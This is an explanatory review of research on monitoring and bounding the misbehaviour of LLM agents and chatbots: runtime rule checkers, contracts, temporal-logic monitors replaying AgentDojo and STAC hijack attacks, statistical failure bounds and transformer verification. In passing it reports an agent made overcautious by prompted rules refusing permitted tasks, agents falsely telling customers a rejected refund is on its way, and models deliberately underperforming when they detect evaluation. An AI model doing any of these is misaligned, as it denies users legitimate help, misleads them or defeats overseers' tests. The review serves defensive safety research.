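The tests used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. There were 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, plus 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids. Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with no safeguard and, for the open models, with two others. AgentSpec applies hand-written rules to tool calls, and DynaGuard asks a separate language model whether a call breaks the policy. These are the retail results for three of the five models:

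| Model and safeguard | Obeyed the policy | Obeyed it and finished the task | Did harm in adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
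| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

Agent-C also reached 100% conformance and 0% harm in every airline test. A sound monitor scores 100% on its own rules by construction, so the figure mainly confirms that the implementation works, and an agent that refused every request would get the same score.

The middle column is more informative. It shows that agents usually completed more of their work when a safeguard blocked some calls than when they had no safeguard. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts a task finished by breaking a rule as a failure. On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 still completed only about 43% with Agent-C, and Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

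Agent-C's main drawback is that it makes tasks take longer. Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 without, or 44% longer. When the smallest Qwen model couldn't delete tokens and had to start each rejected call afresh, its output per step rose from 359 to 600 tokens on the retail tasks, and it completed 36.5% of them instead of 42.1%.

Other monitors have done much worse on τ-bench. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes. The survey calls this the "verifier tax" and notes that the evidence for it comes from a single study. Agent-C's results suggest that the tax is avoidable, at least when the rules are complete enough to block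 those other routes too.

Someone also has to write the rules, and even experts can slip. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The paper's formula for this is:

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

Kamath and colleagues call the rule a faithful translation, but its second half accepts anything with "gift_card" in its name, including a card that belongs to someone else. The shop's own software might catch that.

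They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the English policy. With the smallest Qwen model, these rules gave the same conformance and completion rate as the hand-written ones. That is encouraging, but the two sets of rules could still differ outside the 115 tasks tested. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

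### Replaying recorded attacks

τ-bench's policies are written down, so Kamath and colleagues knew which rules to encode. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, asked how far a few general rules would go without a policy for each application. They ran no agents. Instead, they replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that rules can refer to data such as payees, and "metric" means that they can set time limits.

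The runs came from three collections. AgentDojo contains attempts to hijack agents that handle things like email and banking, and the study used its runs with GPT-4o. STAC contains 483 attacks made up of calls that look harmless one by one. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe. Five rules each required approval before a type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The one for deletion reads:

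`□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))`

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some earlier point". These are the results on STAC and AgentDojo:

| Recorded runs | Runs with an alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

The false-alarm rate is far too high for blocking calls automatically. If one run in a hundred were a successful attack, only about one alarm in 42 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules to select runs for people to review.

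The problem is that the traces hardly ever record an approval. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs does, and only six of the STAC attacks do. When `approved` is false, the rule reduces to "raise an alarm at every deletion", which a simple keyword filter could do as well. Three other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, raised exactly the same 347 alarms on STAC, so the logic wasn't at fault.

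Better record-keeping could not have helped with AgentDojo either, because the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. τ-bench's policies, by contrast, require the agent to ask first. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded conversations, the user gives explicit permission before the agent changes anything. But those recordings contain no labelled attacks, so we can't use them to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

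Where the trace did contain useful history, the monitor became more precise. One rule raised an alarm only if the agent sent money to a payee who hadn't appeared earlier in the account's records. Compared with raising an alarm at every transfer, this rule reduced false alarms on the banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs with GPT-4o, but across all the models in the collection the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. Outsiders can sometimes influence what a trace contains, so a monitor's designers also need reasons to trust the entries it relies on.

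Kekatos and colleagues could not test time limits on real data because none of the three collections records event times. Instead, they wrote their own logs to test a rule that consent expires after 24 hours. MonPoly correctly accepted a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged one after 48 hours. They list twelve fields that future benchmarks should record for every event, including the time, an approval identifier and the state before and after.

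General rules also bring back a little of the grounding problem, because the monitor has to identify which functions are destructive and which are approvals. The study did this by looking for keywords in function names. The first version treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it matched functions for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. One STAC attack escaped detection because the agent called a function named `confirm_for_deletion` just before deleting something, and the monitor counted that call as an approval, although the name doesn't show whether a person was involved.

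### Specific contracts and softer enforcement

More specific rules produce far fewer false alarms. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write each rule as a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption covers what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid information about who may approve refunds. The guarantee covers what the agent must then do, such as getting approval before issuing a refund and refunding at most $42. This split lets the monitor report whether the agent or its surroundings broke the contract. A small state machine tracks each contract, so checking a call takes a fraction of a millisecond and, unlike predicting violations, involves no probabilities.

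They tested this on SOPBench, which has written procedures for seven kinds of customer service, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

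The agent without a safeguard never saw the procedure, so its 32% is weak evidence of how well it follows rules. The prompt, which gave the agent the rules in English, is a more informative comparison for the contracts. It made the agent overcautious, and the agent refused many things it was allowed to do. With a weaker Gemini model, the prompt blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%.

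The contracts missed violations that nobody had written a contract for. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, the monitor caught about 75% of them. They traced almost none of the misses to errors in reading the calls.

On AgentDojo, the contracts reduced successful attacks across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3% and would have interfered with only 0.8% of harmless work. That looks far better than the 29.3% of Kekatos and colleagues, but the contracts had the big advantage of a list of legitimate targets for each task, taken partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A real assistant rarely has such a list before it starts.

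Once a monitor finds a violation, it doesn't have to block the call outright. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tried two milder or harsher alternatives on seven models, using artificial arithmetic tools that the models had to call in a prescribed order. "Block-and-warn" stops a bad call once but lets it through if the model repeats it. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. They gave each rule a weight and scored every run:

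`compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)`

Block-and-warn improved average compliance for five of the seven models and slightly lowered it for two strong ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved most, from 0.596 to 0.867. With soft-block, three models scored lower than they had with no enforcement, because a run that ends early can't recover. Block-and-warn works as a reminder, which may be enough to keep a workflow in order but isn't enough for the identity check, since a model that tries again could get the refund through on its second attempt. An agent can also skip the identity check and still score well. If the check carries a tenth of the total weight, an agent that does everything else properly scores 0.9.

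The study also shows that a model can answer correctly without making its calls in the right order. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of the answers right but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Elkoussy and Perez think that models often send several calls at once instead of waiting for each result. This is mostly harmless in arithmetic, but if a model sends a lookup and a refund together, the money could go out before the lookup has returned a name.

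### Where no tool call gives the problem away

All these monitors check what an agent does, but many of a chatbot's possible failures are in what it writes. Agent-C checks whether the agent may end its run, but passes the final text to the user unchecked. An agent whose refund call was rejected can still tell the customer that the money is on its way. It can also give dangerous medical advice without calling any function. Of the AgentDojo attacks that the contracts missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and in some of them the agent wrote what the attacker wanted in its reply. Catching these failures requires checking the text itself, which introduces grounding errors.

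Results on R-Judge suggest that much of the harm lies outside the calls. The five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged only 23.6% of its unsafe records, mostly because the harm was in the content, such as a privacy leak or bad advice. Xiao and colleagues caught 87.0% of these records, but they derived their contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, and their system can also search the model's text for fixed patterns. The system would probably do less well on risks that nobody had listed.

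A permitted call can also rest on a misunderstanding. Suppose Sofia's order contains a camera and a lens, and she asks to return "the one that doesn't focus", meaning the camera. The agent looks her up, confirms that the order is hers and refunds her original card, following every rule, but it sends back the lens.

Requiring a confirmation first would help only if it really came from Sofia. For tasks that need the customer's approval, Kamath and colleagues added a function called `action_confirmed`, which the language model calls to record the approval in the trace. If Sofia writes "hmm, not sure" and the model treats that as a yes, the trace will contain an approval she never gave. The same thing happened with the restaurant chatbot when its classifier labelled a hesitant reply `confirm`.

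## Bounding how often an opaque model misbehaves

Checks on tool calls don't catch a refund for the lens instead of the camera, or a reply that contains dangerous medical advice. A developer who can't rule out such failures can still try to find out how rare they are. This only requires running the model or calculating what it is likely to write, not understanding the network's internal numbers.

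### A tree of possible replies

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Adding up the probabilities of all the bad replies to a prompt would give the exact failure rate for that prompt, but there are far too many possible replies to do this, even when the replies are very short.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the likely part of this tree. Their tool, LLMchecker, starts from a text and takes the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold `α` or it has `k` of them. It repeats this for each extended text, to a depth of `L` tokens. At each step, it assigns the combined probability of the discarded tokens to a "rest" state, where generation stops.

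The result is a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of each move depends only on the current state. This holds exactly for text because each state is the whole text so far, which is the model's only input. A scoring function gives each text a number, such as a rating of how positive it is. The user then writes a query in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probabilities to temporal logic. `P(F bad)` is the probability that the text eventually becomes bad.

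Suppose a restaurant chatbot has booked nothing and its reply begins "Your table". With invented probabilities, `α = 0.9`, `k = 2` and `L = 3`, the tree looks like this:

| Text so far | Tokens kept | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Your table | "is" 0.7, "has" 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Your table is | "now" 0.5, "not" 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Your table has | "been" 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Your table is now | "booked" 0.6, "ready" 0.3 | 0.1 |
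| Your table is not | "booked" 0.5, "ready" 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Your table has been | "booked" 0.8, "held" 0.1 | 0.1 |

Two paths falsely announce a booking:

```
is, now, booked:      0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.210
has, been, booked:    0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144
P(F false_booking)                    = 0.354
```

A scoring function that merely looked for the word "booked" would also count "Your table is not booked" and return 0.494.

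The tree discards a tenth of the remaining probability at each step, for a total of `1 − 0.9³ = 0.271` after three steps. Any of the discarded text might also announce a booking, so the true probability lies between 0.354 and 0.625. LLMchecker returns the lower figure, but a safety check needs the upper one. A result of zero shows only that the likely branches contain no harm, and a rare failure may well begin with an unlikely token.

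The discarded share also grows with length. Even if every step keeps 99% of the probability, a 100-token reply can lose 63% of it.

Gross and colleagues tested six fairly small models, including Llama 2 7B and two sizes of Gemma, on replies of two to ten tokens. These are some of the results:

| Opening words | Query | Model | Tokens | States | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | leans male | Gemma 2B | 5 | 16,913 | 0.0020 |
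| "The player won because" | leans male | Mistral 7B | 5 | 255,085 | 0.0365 |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | closely matches the novel | Gemma 2B | 5 | 1,843 | 0.06 |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | closely matches the novel | Gemma 7B | 5 | 1,823 | 0.33 |
| "The exam was" | clearly positive | Llama 2 7B | 4 | 690 | 0.01 |
| "Our story" | stays easy to read | Gemma 2B | 10 | 3,906 | 0.0158 |

The Mistral result took more than 13 hours to compute for five tokens. It used `α = 0.8`, so the tree may have discarded up to 67% of the probability, or more wherever the limit of 15 tokens per step took effect. The results don't include this discarded share, so the settings alone can't rule out a true value of 70%. The loss may be much smaller in practice. In a two-token test with Gemma 2B, lowering the limit from 32,000 tokens per step to nine reduced the tree from 9,637 states to 499, but the probability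 fell only from 0.005 to 0.004.

Each result also covers only one opening. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with other words, male-leaning text was much more probable with "athlete" or "champ" than with "contestant" or "jock".

A lower bound is still useful for showing that a model is dangerous. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree for harmful replies, guided by a pattern in the network's internal numbers that tends to separate harmful examples from harmless ones. Poor guidance can't make the bound wrong, because the total probability of harmful replies in part of the tree can't exceed the total for the whole tree. Their method assumes that a harmful text stays harmful however it continues. This assumption suits instructions for a weapon better than "Your table is now booked", whose meaning changes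 if the reply continues "by someone else".

### Predicting trouble in a running agent

A tree of texts soon becomes too large to cover a whole conversation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, instead builds a much smaller Markov chain from recorded runs of an agent, leaving out most of what happens in them.

An expert first chooses a few true-or-false statements. For a household robot, these might be "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot has been away too long". Each combination of true and false values is a state, and the program counts how often the recorded runs move from one state to another. In one example, 31 of the 184 moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to the stove being on, a probability of 16.85%. The program can also add one to the count of every physically possible move, so that those missing from the recorded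 runs don't get a probability of zero.

While the agent works, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this is below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini in control:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
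| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the agent works better on both measures than stopping it at a threshold of 0.5. Stopping it at 0.9 prevents nearly all unsafe behaviour, but mostly by preventing the agent from doing its task.

Wang and colleagues measured warning times only on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning times in seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. The shortest is useless because the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to compute its answer. At 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but this isn't evidence of better prediction, because the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was already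 75%.

A theorem guarantees that, with enough recorded runs, the method's predicted probability is within a chosen distance of the true one, with a chosen confidence. To get within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the driving models needed 185 to 1,016 runs. The household models needed 530 to 100,000 runs for a stronger version of the guarantee. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario or task, and acknowledge that this is too few for the guarantee. A margin of 0.1 is also far too wide for rare failures, since it can't distinguish a failure rate of zero from one in ten.

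The theorem also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This was true of the tree of texts, but here it depends on the expert's choice of statements. In a refund chatbot, a customer who has just arrived and one who has been arguing for an hour could be in the same state, although the model may be much more likely to give in to the second. Recording more runs wouldn't correct this. If a statement is about what the chatbot has promised in prose, someone also has to solve the grounding problem first.

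### No failures in n trials

The most direct method is to run the model many times and count the failures. If each trial fails independently with probability `p`, the chance of getting through `n` trials without a failure is `(1 − p)^n`. The 95% upper bound is the value of `p` at which this chance is only 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step works because `ln(1 − p)` is very close to `−p` when `p` is small. To bound the failure rate at one in a million, a developer therefore needs about three million trials with no failures. A single failure raises the bound from `3/n` to about `4.7/n`.

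The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the bound still has a 5% chance of passing.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983, to AI safety tests. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.57%. Such a result is more useful for common failures than for rare ones. It favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but 0.05% over 0.1% by only about 1.3 to 1.

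Even a failure rate of one in a million conversations may be too high, because a service with a million conversations a day could meet that bound and still average one failure a day. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that aviation regulators want critical functions to fail no more than once in a billion operating hours. Showing this by the same rule would take three billion operating hours without a failure.

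Comparing two safe-looking models is also difficult. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model tested before and after extra training. If neither version fails in 2,000 runs, both have the same upper bound on their failure rate, 0.15%, and the test can't show whether the training helped. The paper proposes making failures more common by reversing the change that training made to the network's token scores, counting them, and working back to the rate in the normal setting. This gives an estimate instead of a bound, and it depends on the failure rate changing predictably between the two settings.

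Another approach is to test more often on the inputs where failures are concentrated, then correct for the extra testing when calculating the overall failure rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this method because ordinary sampling would take about ten million runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million.

### Estimating failures from near misses

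A classifier's confidence scores are informative even when it makes no mistakes. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) uses these scores to estimate how often a small random change to a sentence would change the label the classifier assigns.

The RoMA method makes many variations of one sentence, either by replacing characters, as in a typing error, or by slightly changing the words' embeddings. For each variation, it records the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong label. If these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, with or without rescaling, RoMA calculates how much of the curve lies beyond the point where the label would change.

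Suppose 500 variations give the wrong label an average confidence of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the label changes at 0.50. That threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the average, and about 0.009% of a normal curve lies beyond it. If none of the 500 variations changed the label, counting failures would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. The curve gives a figure almost 70 times lower from the same data, but this assumes that confidence still follows the curve where there are no observations.

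Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with Exact Count, which splits the input space into smaller and smaller pieces until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the pieces. On the six small networks that Exact Count could finish within 24 hours, the two methods agreed within one percentage point. RoMA took about eight minutes for each, while Exact Count took four minutes to an hour. On six others, including networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, Exact Count ran out of time and RoMA finished in under 16 minutes.

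This is good evidence for RoMA at high failure rates. In the six cases with an exact answer, between 10.6% and 95% of the inputs were unsafe, so an error of one percentage point hardly matters. The same error would make the estimate worthless if the failure rate were one in a million. Also, none of these networks processed language.

The language tests used two versions of BERT, a model with 110 million parameters, trained to label sentences as positive or negative. When the embeddings were changed, the scores followed a normal curve for 82% of the 1,821 sentences with the first version and 75% with the second. An estimated 97.18% of variations kept the correct label with the first version, and 96.60% with the second.

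The curve didn't fit typing errors, even after rescaling. Levy and colleagues could still check their estimates, because there are few enough single-character replacements to try them all. For the better version, a sample of 500 sentences gave an estimate of 94.44%, and the exact figure was 94.61%. This supports using sampling to measure an average, but not using the curve to predict rare failures.

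RoMA has been proposed as a possible runtime monitor, but its typing-error test is too slow for a live chat. The test took more than ten hours for the 1,821 sentences, or at least 20 seconds each. The embedding test took just over a second per sentence. Both tests concern a classifier's label, so they apply more directly to the NLU component of a pipeline chatbot than to a model that writes its own replies.

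Levy and Perl want regulators to set an acceptable failure rate and use RoMA to certify that a system meets it. They call the result a "definitive" upper bound, which is too strong for a figure that depends on the shape of a fitted curve. They also make clear that RoMA measures random errors and does not cover attackers. RoMA estimates only the share of random changes that cause failures, whereas a guarantee for every input in a region would also cover an attacker who stayed inside that region.

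### Users and attackers

The `3/n` bound assumes that real conversations come from the same distribution as the tests. If they don't, but no kind of conversation is more than ten times as common in real use as in the tests, the real failure rate is at most ten times the rate in the tests. There is no such limit for kinds of conversation that never appear in the tests.

Attackers choose messages that make the model fail. Suppose ordinary users see a failure less than once in a million conversations, but one conversation in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds a tenth of the time. Then the attacks alone cause ten failures per million conversations. Attackers can also retry a prompt, and one that works once in 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 300.

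Skilled testers can provide better evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000. But the testers' success rates are hard to know, especially against a new model.

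Repeating the same prompts bounds the failure rate only for those prompts, because the trials aren't independent samples of what users might type. A developer could reach three million trials by running each of AdvBench's 520 prompts almost 6,000 times. But suppose the model always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never fails on the rest. There is a 59% chance that the 520 prompts include none that cause a failure, and then no trial will show one, however often the prompts are repeated.

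Kaur also notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect that they are being evaluated. A model that hides a dangerous ability this way could pass any number of tests and still be unsafe in real use.

### Updates and judges

A bound applies only to the model version, instructions and settings that were tested. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled the same model with the same prompt at two temperatures, they found no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0. As Ferrando points out, language models are continually updated, and after each update the earlier trials are not direct evidence about the new version.

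Live conversations can't always supply enough data. A chatbot with 10,000 conversations a day would need 300 days to collect three million. If the provider updates the model every 90 days, the developer can collect at most 900,000 conversations per version. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3.3 in a million.

Someone or something also has to decide whether each reply was a failure. Nazeri and colleagues assume a "safety oracle" for this, which can be a list of forbidden words, another neural network or a person. At one minute per reply, people would need 50,000 hours to judge three million replies, or about 25 years for one full-time employee.

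An automatic judge is much cheaper, but its mistakes affect the bound. If it independently misses one failure in five, the bound rises from `3/n` to `3.75/n`, which is easy to correct for. But if it always misses a particular kind of failure, more trials won't reveal it. If the judge also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, three million trials will produce about 3,000 false alarms, which a person will have to review before anyone can say there were no failures.

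A program can reliably check whether a chatbot followed rules about tool calls. It can search three million traces for refunds made without an identity lookup, and it doesn't have to interpret any prose. But the same program would count Sofia's conversation as a success, even though the chatbot refunded the wrong item.

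## Proving properties from the network's weights

A proof could cover the failures that sampling misses, because it would follow from the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) instead of from a sample of conversations. But there are too many inputs to check one by one. A computer that ran 10^18 prompts a second would need about 3 × 10^74 years to run all 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens. A proof therefore has to cover whole sets of inputs at once, as the proofs about the "Are you a robot?" classifier did.

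### Bounding one attention score

Transformers use attention to move information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. A layer combines several heads with ordinary neurons, and its output goes to the next layer.

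Bound propagation starts with a range for each number in the input and works out a range for every later number, layer by layer. Each range must contain every value the number can take. Multiplying by a fixed weight is easy to handle, but an attention score is harder to bound because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input.

Suppose a query `q` and a key `k` are single numbers (in GPT-2 they have 64 each), and a change `e` in the input can be anything from −1 to 1:

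```
q = 2 + e
k = 2 − e
score = q × k = 4 − e²
```

The score ranges from 3 to 4, but the crudest method gives a range of 1 to 9 because it tracks only that `q` and `k` each lie between 1 and 3. A score of 9 would need both to be 3, which is impossible because they always add up to 4.

Linear bounds keep track of `e`. Since `q` is at least 1 and `k` is at most 3, `(q − 1)(k − 3)` can't be positive. Multiplying this out gives:

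`q × k ≤ 3q + k − 3 = 5 + 2e`

The score is therefore at most 7. Swapping the roles of `q` and `k` gives another upper bound, `5 − 2e`, which also reaches 7. The average of two upper bounds is also an upper bound, and averaging these two cancels `e` and leaves 5. The same method with `(q − 1)(k − 1) ≥ 0` gives a lower bound of 3, which is exact.

Now suppose one other token competes for attention with a fixed score of 3.5. Softmax gives the first token a weight of `1 / (1 + exp(3.5 − score))`:

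| Method | Range of the score | Range of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges for `q` and `k` | 1 to 9 | 0.076 to 0.996 |
| One linear upper bound | 3 to 7 | 0.378 to 0.971 |
| Average of two linear upper bounds | 3 to 5 | 0.378 to 0.818 |
| Exact | 3 to 4 | 0.378 to 0.622 |

The weight does stay below 0.9, but the methods in the first two rows can't prove it. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses an optimiser to choose the best mixture of the two upper bounds for each product.

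Verifiers also lose information at the softmax, because they often pass it only a separate range for each score. This discards which scores rise together and how the scores relate to the values. If the same change in the input raises a token's score and lowers its value, the verifier still combines the highest score with the highest value, although no input produces both. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute the exact worst case from the score ranges, and proves that no method can do better with those ranges alone. Even so, the share of cases certified in an artificial test fell from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32.

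Depth makes this worse because each layer starts with ranges that are already too wide. If each of 12 layers made them three times too wide and these factors multiplied, the final range would be more than 500,000 times too wide. Bounding each operation separately also assumes that all the operations can reach their worst case together. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) used a formula to calculate how much this assumption widens the range for one part of GPT-2, the effect of a layer on a later head after subtracting a straight-line approximation. The formula typically predicted a 140-fold overestimate. For very small changes to the input, the widely used tool CROWN overestimated by even more than predicted.

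### From small classifiers to GPT-2

Shi and colleagues published the first verification method for transformers in 2020, using one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound for every product. Liu and colleagues still used it as their baseline in 2026. They tested ten classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, the deepest with six layers, and let the embedding of a single word vary. Mixing the bounds hardly improved on the baseline with one layer, but with six layers it certified changes up to 3.6 times as large.

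In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended verification to the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They knew of no earlier verification of a model that size from input to output. They tried to prove that the most probable next token would stay the same if every number in the prompt's embeddings could vary by up to 0.002. They succeeded for 45 of 50 prompts when they compared that token only with the other leading candidates (20 tokens in all), but for only 20 prompts when they compared it with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

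With the 355-million-parameter version, they examined only which token each head in the second layer attends to most. They certified 41.1% of cases for changes of up to 0.0005, which took about 45 minutes per prompt. Their attacks failed to change the answer in 90.9% of cases, so the true share of robust cases lies between these two figures.

The results that span several layers aren't quite proofs. Zhang and colleagues approximate the layers with a linear function and estimate the error by sampling. In the GPT-2 output tests, they double the estimate for safety. They call the certificates sound, and attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials, but a sample can miss the worst case. They also have a strict formula for the error, but it gives looser bounds.

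The changes are also tiny. By their own calibration, 0.002 is at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest text made by replacing one token with another. The certified region therefore contains no text except the original prompt, which is the most extreme form of the embedding gap. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, and the largest model in Gema and colleagues' study of written reasoning has about 13,000 times as many parameters.

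Ataei's method bounds a whole head at once instead of one operation at a time. On GPT-2, it gave tighter bounds than CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons, but it typically took 10 to 22 seconds for each, compared with about 0.02 seconds or less for CROWN.

### How hard an exact answer is

An exact verifier would avoid loose bounds, but it would take much more computation. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that exact verification of networks with ReLU neurons is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every such network would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found one.

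Attention is hard to verify even without those neurons. Ataei proved that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard for a single head with only two tokens, if both can vary within boxes. Once the scores can move by a moderate amount, no fast algorithm can even approximate the worst case well in general, unless all NP problems have fast solutions. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax, but in Ataei's proof the hardness comes from the product of query and key.

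The worst case for one attention head is easy to compute exactly if the query is fixed, or if each token can only be replaced by words from a list, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. With ten candidates for each of 20 tokens, there are 10^20 possible prompts, but the calculation needs only about 2,000 scores. This method doesn't extend to a deep network, because the vectors that reach the second layer are mixtures of many tokens, so they no longer come from a short list.

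Hardness results like these concern the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Some stronger results in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so verification claims that relied on it have lost that support. NP-completeness doesn't depend on the hypothesis. A method that takes less than exponential time can still be hopelessly slow for a network with billions of weights.

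### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Bound propagation does not rely on understanding how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) first worked out a network's method and then used it to shorten the proof. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

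Their method is simple. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number that is smaller by one, and then copies what it attends to.

There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so running the model on all of them is also a proof. Knowing how the model is built saves most of this work. Take the input 5, 40, 12, 23. Gross and colleagues proved that a model of this design must get it right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right. These have the same largest number and the same last number, but at most one other number, such as 5, 40, 5, 23 and 12, 40, 12, 23. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and assume the worst about everything it leaves out:

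| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group small numbers together and bound parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two of the matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the approximation error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

Checking the simpler inputs takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The guarantee in the last row is worthless, since guessing would be right 1.6% of the time.

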